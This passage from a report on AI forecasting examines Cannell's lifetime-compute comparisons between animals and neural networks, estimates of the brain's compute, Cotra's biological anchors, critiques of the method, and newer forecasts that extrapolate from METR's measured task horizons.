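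Comparisons between animals and machines depend on impressions. Cannell imagined a committee of experts ranking the systems, but he made the rankings himself. He thought most people would place DQN near the honey bee or perhaps the lizard, and VPT near the cat. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, about eight years' worth, and can craft diamond tools, which Cannell doubted a raven could do without a lot of help. It isn't obvious whether this should count for more than a raven's ability to find food and raise young, which VPT lacks. Cannell acknowledged that direct comparisons between specialists in different fields are mostly meaningless.

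He had more success matching a network with the part of a brain that does similar work. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, used about 10^21 operations, the same as his estimate for an owl monkey's visual cortex. He ranked CLIP between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human. He got the monkey's rough figure by dividing the human total by ten thousand to allow for a smaller brain, a shorter childhood and the share of the brain devoted to vision.

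The table covers 14 powers of ten from roundworm to human, so a tenfold or even hundredfold error in any row would leave the broad order intact. Because errors of that size are possible, the table is little help in comparing systems whose compute differs by less. If intelligence were strictly proportional to lifetime compute, a person would also be twice as intelligent at 60 as at 30. For the smallest brains, as Cannell concedes, evolution supplied far more of the animal's competence than learning did.

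### Why Ethereum mining doesn't count

Until September 2022, computers earned the cryptocurrency ether by guessing numbers, putting each one through a scrambling function and checking whether the result met a target. Cannell estimated that about three million graphics cards did this for nearly five years. In that time, they could have performed 5 × 10^28 ordinary operations, 5,000 times his lifetime total for a human brain.

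Mining is purely blind search, and it produced no intelligence. A failed guess gave no information about where to look next, and the miners built no model that could help with another problem. A large amount of search is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

Mining isn't a counterexample to Cannell's model because it has no capacity and no data and doesn't use a flexible learning method, so it fails the model's conditions. Excluding it is reasonable, but much of the model's explanation then depends on those conditions. If a neural network used 10^25 operations and performed badly, a supporter could say that its design was inefficient. Cannell answers that evolution and the market both select against waste, so successful brains and networks should be close to efficient. This gives an independent reason to expect the efficiency condition to hold, but choosing only successful systems also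 removes many of the cases that could count against the model.

### How much computation a brain performs

The human total cannot be measured directly, and estimates of it vary by far more than the hundredfold difference between sparse and dense counting. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the computing power a machine would need to match the brain's abilities. His preferred method starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signal per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, which he thinks would plausibly also cover learning and the neurons' own calculations. He considers 10^15 operations per second more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

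A second method starts with the retina, whose work we understand better, and scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, an early forecaster of machine intelligence, assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes a billion calculations per second. Estimates from neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals are 10^13 to 10^14. Scaled up, Moravec's figure gives at most 10^15 operations per second and the networks' figures give at least 10^16, so the result depends heavily on what the retina is assumed to do. The networks may also use many more operations than the task requires.

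Carlsmith argues that there may be no single correct figure for the brain's compute. Engineers can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a brick bridge in place of a steel one, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

Later estimates still differ. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and explains that estimates rise by orders of magnitude when they include calculations inside the neurons' branches and slower chemical signals. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) derives much higher values from its own model. The table shows each estimate multiplied by a billion seconds.

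| Estimate | Operations per second | Total over a billion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Cannell, sparse count | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| Cannell, dense count | 10^16 | 10^25 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 10^25 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 9 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^27 |

Training runs passed the human total before GPT-3 if the low end of this range is right, but no known run has reached the high end. The number of operations may also not be the scarce resource. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the speed of connections between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal-sized brain. They add that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy would need.

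### Neuron counts and animal intelligence

Comparisons among animals avoid converting neurons into operations, and they give the idea some support. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reviews evidence that self-control and general cognitive scores are strongly related to absolute brain size across species. In primates, *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* finds that absolute brain size and the proportion of neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) predict ability better than brain size relative to the body. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives an example where relative size predicts wrongly, since capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their size than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive measures.

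The evidence for neuron counts is weaker. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, their contribution to ability remains ambiguous even in primates, the most studied group. If more neurons meant more intelligence, the effect should also appear within a species. It does appear in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but a study of laboratory mice didn't find it. In humans, neuron number, measured indirectly, has a moderate influence that differs markedly between the sexes.

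The human result is relevant to Branwen's suggestion that more intelligent people have more compute. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of neurons in the cortex can differ by a factor of two or more between individuals. A doubling is tiny on Cannell's scale, but on a strict reading of his formula it should double a person's intelligence. A moderate correlation is consistent with the view that more neurons help, but differences in how people use them could also matter a lot.

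Results also depend on the test. In one common memory task, an animal sees an item, waits, and must then choose the matching item from several. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* cites a review that found no difference between mammals, birds and bees on this task, and no advantage for monkeys and apes, although Cannell estimates that a cat learns with 20,000 times as many operations as a bee.

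Some biologists object to any such ranking. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises researchers who treat certain brain regions as general-purpose computers, detached from the senses and the body, that differ mainly in capacity. *Adding the neuro to cognition* warns that many regions do work that few people would call cognition, so total brain size is a poor substitute for testing the animals. Cannell could accept that criticism and count only the relevant regions, as he does for vision and language, but the choice of regions can change the ranking.

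### Scale and culture, or a new design?

Unlike chimpanzees, humans have science and cities. Cannell argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, and that culture explains the rest of the gap. A gap this large could instead mean that human evolution found a new kind of brain, in which case matching the brain's compute wouldn't be enough to match its intelligence.

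An animal learns only from its own life. Once early humans could pass on skills through language, each generation could start with much of what the previous one had learned. Useful knowledge made larger brains and longer childhoods more valuable, which allowed more knowledge to accumulate. Cannell compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which needs a critical mass to start but no new physics. He estimates that one brain takes in about 10^16 bits by age 30, while an educated person also has access, in highly compressed form, to the 10^27 bits humanity has experienced.

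Anatomy mostly supports Cannell. The human brain has the same main structures as other mammals' brains, and about 19% of its neurons are in the cortex, within the 12% to 25% that *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives for most mammals. Humans do have far more neurons than macaques, at least 87 billion compared with 6.4 billion. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which prolong growth before birth, may have contributed to this increase. Cannell adds that evolution had too little time, and made too few genetic changes, to produce a major new component.

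Scale and design are hard to separate, though. As brains grow, neurons in different regions move farther apart. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* explains that the cortex then has to reorganise, which can divide it into more specialised modules. A mutation that only makes the brain larger could therefore also change how it works. One online commenter pointed to an experiment in which mice became smarter after researchers gave them human glial cells, which support neurons. Cannell admitted he wouldn't have predicted the result, which suggests that human brain cells may differ in quality as well as number.

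Elephants challenge an explanation based on scale because they have about three times as many neurons as humans. Most of these are in the cerebellum, where the typical neuron has only a few synapses. The elephant's cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human number, so Cannell concludes that elephants probably have fewer synapses than humans. This is a good answer because his formula counted synapses from the start.

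His answer for whales is less convincing. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with Cannell's figure of 15 billion for humans, and reaches sexual maturity about 50% faster. If each neuron has as many synapses as a human one, and the whale's training lasts two thirds as long, its total is about 1.6 times the human one, and the formula ranks it above us. Cannell replies that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools, and that a large brain is less of a burden for a large body. Weaker selection, he suggests, may therefore explain why these whales never started a chain reaction of their own. He also says the density of synapses in whale brains is uncertain. If it turns out to be similar to ours, the quality of an animal's experience would have to matter as much as the amount of computation, and P does not include quality.

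### Beyond the human total

By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. The Grok 4 figure is about 50 times Cannell's total for a human. Some of the estimates can't be used to test his model, because Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others from their test scores. That method already assumes the relationship between compute and performance that is being tested.

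Cannell accepted that GPT-4 had used perhaps slightly more compute than a human brain and was clearly not quite as general. He divided an intelligent system into three parts: a model that predicts the world, a planner, and a critic that judges how good an outcome is. He thought GPT-4 was mostly a predictive model, with a little of the critic and no planner. He compared making a language model larger to enlarging the brain's language areas while leaving out the rest. He also pointed out that a transformer can process a whole training text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time, so current chips speed up its learning from past experience much more than its gathering of new experience.

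Cannell had already written in 2022 that compute only sets an upper limit on what a system can do and that new algorithms might be necessary, so his diagnosis isn't simply an excuse after the fact. Later progress fits it fairly well. Reinforcement learning gave reasoning models something like a planner, and they later proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

But the same history counts against P as a measure of intelligence. If better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in compute each year, a model trained three years after GPT-4 with the same compute should be far more capable, yet it would have the same P. Growth in the largest training runs also slowed for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes two likely reasons, a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A ranking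 by lifetime compute can separate a bee from a raven, but it does not reflect these gains in efficiency.

### How much data people and models need

Cannell estimates that a person has heard, read or thought about three billion words by age 30, equivalent to six billion tokens. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many. In Besiroglu's formula for language models, training on six billion tokens leaves a loss at least 0.55 nats above the floor, however large the network is, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla. The formula therefore implies that a transformer trained once on the words a person encounters could not learn language as well as Chinchilla with any amount of compute. Training on the same words several times would help somewhat.

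People also receive a great deal of information that isn't language. Counting everything the eyes send to the brain, Cannell estimates that a person receives 10^16 bits by age 30, a thousand times his figure for Chinchilla's training text. Whether a person learns from far more data than a language model or far less therefore depends on whether this input counts as data.

The visual data probably can't explain the difference. One participant in an online discussion pointed out that people blind from birth still develop human intelligence without most of those bits. He concluded that the brain must somehow generate a large amount of training material from a little outside data. Cannell suggests instead that the brain gives up some compute efficiency to learn more from each example. If the brain's language areas hold a tenth of its synapses, they have about 20 trillion, or more than 3,000 for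 each token a person encounters by age 30, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 training tokens.

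## Forecasts that turn compute into dates

If compute largely determines intelligence, a forecaster can estimate how much compute human-level AI needs and when someone will be able to afford it. Hans Moravec did this in 1988 and arrived at 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the same method to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which recounts this history, considers their record surprisingly good. These early forecasters compared computers' speed with the number of operations a brain performs each second. Later forecasters have mostly estimated the total number of operations needed to train a system, a much larger and less certain number.

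### The recipe

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate R, the number of operations that training would take with today's methods.
2. Estimate S, the number of operations in the largest training run that anyone can afford today.
3. Project how fast S will grow through higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms, and find the year when it reaches R.

If spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency double s, h and a times a year, the wait in years is

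log₂(R/S) / (s + h + a).

Suppose training would take 10^32 operations and a developer in 2025 can buy 4 × 10^26 for $1 billion. The gap is about 18 doublings. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists the growth rates that Ajeya Cotra used in the best-known forecast of this kind. In that forecast, spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every two and a half, and better algorithms halve the number of operations needed every two to three. If algorithms halve it every two and a half years, the three trends together close 1.3 doublings a year, and the developer can afford the training run after 13.8 years.

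| Change to the example | Doublings per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2039 |
| Requirement is ten times higher | 1.3 | 2041 |
| Spending stops growing at $10 billion | 1.3, then 0.8 | 2043 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 2.5 | 2032 |

A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than three years, while a different rate of algorithmic progress moves it by almost seven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of that rate, from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. Any rate in that range gives a date of 2031 or 2032 in the example.

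### Cotra's biological anchors

In her 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She concentrated on compute partly because it had grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of image classifiers had grown only 44-fold since 2012. To estimate how much compute such a model would need, she asked how much had gone into "training" the human brain. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the figures from a summary by Epoch AI.

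| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A search over as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
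| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. One sentence can be enough for a network that answers true-or-false questions, but a network that runs a company might need months of experience. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, Cotra assumed that a human-level machine would perform about 10^16 operations per second. If it needed 10^14 training examples of nine hours each, training would take about 3 × 10^34 operations, the figure for the medium horizon. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

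Counting only the brain's operations gave an estimate of about 10^27 for the lifetime anchor. She raised it because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's, and because the lower number implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would already have been transformative.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart because they differ in how much of the search is already done. The lifetime anchor fits if researchers' networks start with an inductive bias about as useful as a newborn's. If researchers instead have to rediscover that bias, searching no more efficiently than natural selection did, the evolution anchor fits better.

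Cotra combined the weighted anchors with her growth rates and put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her calculated median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### Repeating evolution's search

*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's derivation of the largest figure. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. About 10^21 nematodes (tiny worms) are alive at any time, and Cotra assumed that each performs 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10^25 operations per second in total, or 10^41 over the whole period. Today's seven billion humans would add almost as much, at 10^15 operations per second each, but there were far fewer people for most of our history, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

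The estimate covers only neurons, as Sempere points out, but a simulation of evolution would also have to simulate the world they react to, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. The computation this takes depends on how detailed that world must be. Sempere estimates that the game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. One such world shared by all the worms would add almost nothing to the total, but a separate one for each worm would take 50 million times as many operations as the neurons.

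Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already made a similar estimate using insects. They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. They calculated that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. But the inputs they list give a lower end of 10^34, or about 3 × 10^41 operations over the year, which is close to Cotra's total. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and they concluded that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap.

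They also argued that nobody would need to repeat the whole search. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. In dangerous environments, a clever animal that matures slowly may die before it benefits from its cleverness. An engineer could test candidates directly on reasoning, in a simple artificial world, without simulating whole lives. Shulman and Bostrom said that such shortcuts could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to choose between these figures. Cotra allowed at most five. The evolution anchor is therefore an estimate of the compute for one wasteful search, and a better search could need almost any smaller amount.

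### Was Earth lucky?

The compute required could also be higher. Everyone who studies the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, repeating evolution from scratch would take about a million attempts on average, and the requirement would rise from 10^41 to 10^47 operations.

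Whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, ten people wake up in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand do. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms and tails only 1% of people, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours the possibility with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see your room number, and heads and tails equally likely afterwards.

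Adding the second assumption makes the evolutionary argument very strong. More planets with intelligent life mean more observers like us, so our existence would outweigh even trillion-trillion-to-one evidence that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. With self-sampling alone, our existence provides no evidence either way, and we have to look for evidence in events that our existence didn't require.

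Octopuses, for example, last shared an ancestor with humans at least 560 million years ago, and it was a small worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve memory and tool use, and crows and elephants developed similar abilities on other branches. Since humans could have evolved even if octopuses had not become intelligent, these cases suggest that the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly complex mind is not extraordinarily improbable. But all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and their kind of intelligence may not scale up to ours.

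The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps succeed, they occur at roughly random times during the habitable period. The chance that all n fall within the first fraction f of that period is f^n. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and would have stayed habitable for about 1.1 billion more, so f is about 0.8. The chance of humans arriving at least this early is 52% with three hard steps, 22% with seven, and about one in three billion with a hundred.

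So evolution probably didn't depend on hundreds of unlikely steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. This supports Cannell's view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. But the argument limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. On a planet where intelligence evolved, a step that normally takes a million times the planet's lifetime leaves the same record as one that takes ten times its lifetime.

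Luck in evolution before the first neurons matters less to Cotra's forecast than luck after them, because engineers don't have to reinvent cells. The evidence from octopuses and timing mostly concerns the later period, so it makes 10^41 more reasonable as a cautious estimate but doesn't make it a strict upper limit.

### Cannell's dates

Cannell's 2022 forecast relied almost entirely on the lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at 5%. His figure for a human lifetime, 10^25 operations, was a thousand times lower than hers. He extended the trend in the largest training runs, adjusted it for the approaching physical limits of chips, and worked out when it would reach his totals for different brains. By this method, AI should have matched a roundworm in the mid-1990s, a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, and a raven between 2016 and 2024. It would match a human between 2026 and 2032, and he put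 the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 75%.

He thought the forecast would hold even if chips stopped improving, because Nvidia's next generation could perform 10^25 operations in under 1,000 chip-years, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He thought the greater risks were that the human brain has a special design after all or that companies would prefer narrow systems.

GPT-4's training compute passed his human total by 2023, so compute alone would have put human-level AI three years before his window opened. He had allowed for a delay because he expected that new algorithms would be necessary and that many teams would first need routine access to this much compute. His forecast therefore depended partly on how long researchers take to find good methods once they have enough compute to test them, which his formula doesn't include. The window has only just opened, so it's too early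 to judge the date.

### A date from prediction loss

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a forecasting method that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. They asked how well a model would have to predict human text before a judge couldn't tell its writing from a person's. A model that could write convincing scientific papers could presumably do much of the work of a scientist, so the compute needed to train it should be enough for transformative AI.

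The calculation uses the loss above the floor. If the floor is the true unpredictability of human text, this excess is the average evidence per token that a perfect judge gains about whether a human or the model wrote a text. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Chinchilla's excess is 0.157 nats per token, so the judge needs about 29 tokens. For a 10,000-token paper to pass as human, the excess would have to fall to 0.00046 nats per token. That takes about 10^38 operations by the scaling formula given earlier.

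Human judges need more text than an ideal judge. If they need 50 times as much, an excess of 0.023 is enough, and the requirement falls from about 10^38 operations to about 3 × 10^28, a factor of more than three billion. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since Chinchilla, the largest known training run of 2025 came close to the lower figure, while the higher one would be far out of reach. The method has a better foundation than an analogy with worms, but it doesn't give a narrower range of dates.

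It also assumes that loss is a good measure of ability, although reasoning models improved greatly with little change in loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when comparing the largest models with those a developer can train on a small fixed budget. The gap between them shrinks over time when measured by loss but keeps growing on some other measures.

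### Can one search predict the cost of another?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach in a series of imagined dialogues, the first with Moravec in 1988. His main objection was that we can infer little about how much compute one process will need from how much a different process uses. Evolution found the brain by blind selection, and a child learns with a brain that this selection has already shaped. Engineers search in a third way, so we shouldn't expect the compute they need to match the total for either evolution or a child.

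The lamp puzzle shows how large the mismatch can be. Solving equations can find the answer in a tiny fraction of the steps needed to try every set of switches, but someone who knew only how many steps the full search takes would not know that.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he said he used the anchors to limit the range of plausible dates. He reasoned that if brute-force training with known methods would work by a certain year, transformative AI should arrive by that year, and possibly earlier because someone may find a cheaper way first. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence and argued that if better methods will predictably arrive before brute force becomes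 affordable, 2050 is too late as a central estimate.

Karnofsky's reading makes the method easier to defend, but Cotra did offer 2050 as her median. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the two anchors that count a biological process directly. The three horizon anchors, which have 65% of the weight, use the brain only to set the size of the network and estimate how much training it needs from measurements on machines.

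### Which estimates failed

By early 2026, most forecasts of human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, earlier than Cotra's median of 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) looked for the mistake in Cotra's forecast, using John Crox's review, which compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson. In 2023, Davidson had extended the model to include AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

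Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of compute. Their main error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch's data showed a gain of 200%. They also left out the growing length of training runs, which had a smaller effect. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Alexander puts the total distance at about twelve powers of ten, which would take almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the measured rate. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

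Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years, because researchers can improve more quickly on a narrow test than on a transformative model. Alexander explains that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where there is more room for improvement, than on old, easy ones. Even the unadjusted 16 months would have meant efficiency gains of only about 70% a year.

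In this report's terms, Cotra's forecast was nearly right about search volume and badly wrong about search efficiency. Alexander still finds the result encouraging for the method, because correcting one number would have brought the forecast close to today's forecasts. But agreement with other forecasts isn't a successful prediction, since many forecasters use the same data. The method is also easy to adjust. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, recalls changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

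Alexander also reconsidered two critics' objections. nostalgebraist had argued that the forecast depended almost entirely on Moore's law, and that its estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. The second, lesser objection proved more important. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander thinks none has appeared. He counts reasoning models as a change in pace, too small to matter on a scale of twelve powers of ten. This is debatable, because reasoning models improved ability in a way that training compute and loss barely reflect. Alexander still thinks Yudkowsky was right about dates, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would look for a replacement before 2050.

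### The anchors and the largest training runs

Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same training would have taken about 10^29 operations with the methods Cotra assumed. That is ten times her lifetime anchor, yet AI has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so her low weight for that anchor looks reasonable. The short-horizon anchor is about 800 times higher than Grok 4's adjusted total.

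If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor in late 2030 and the evolution anchor in 2037. The last date isn't realistic, because if spending rose 2.5-fold a year as part of that growth, the cost of a training run would go from $500 million to $20 trillion by then.

Even the nearer dates assume that training runs keep growing, but some of the most capable models of 2026, including some of Anthropic's, took less compute to train than Grok 4 did. A forecaster who tracked only the largest training runs would have missed much of the year's progress.

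### Forecasts from measured tasks

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", now estimates the compute requirement from what AI systems can already do. Its model starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and convert that point into an amount of effective compute. They consider such measurements better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

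METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and three months of work in early 2028. If it doubled only every seven months, those dates would be mid-2028 and spring 2029.

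This calculation has the same form as the compute recipe and some of the same weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon is long enough, and METR can measure horizons only on tasks with checkable answers. But a measured horizon already includes the gains from algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each one.

A simple extrapolation leaves out the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The project's 2025 model therefore has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires the judgement to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human help. When the forecasters revised how they modelled research automation, their estimate for full automation of coding moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032, a larger shift than the new data had caused.

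In this model, training compute still multiplies the gains from better software, though software supplies more than half of the progress in most of the project's simulations. Researchers also need compute to run experiments, which limits how much automation can help and makes choosing experiments well very important in the model. Suppose one round of research takes a day of coding and three days of running experiments. Instant coding shortens it from four days to three. If better judgement also halved the number of experiments, the round would take a day and a half.

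It is hard to measure how much AI already accelerates research. In July, METR (2026) proposed calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents at a research task. In the NanoGPT speedrun described earlier, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated the agents' expenditure horizon at between zero and $3,000. These preliminary results suggest the agents were worth using only for small budgets, if at all.

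In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, relying mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A median that moves by several years within twelve months is a reason for caution about the new dates, even if the evidence behind them is better.

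Forecasters who relied on judgement instead of compute also tended to underestimate progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.
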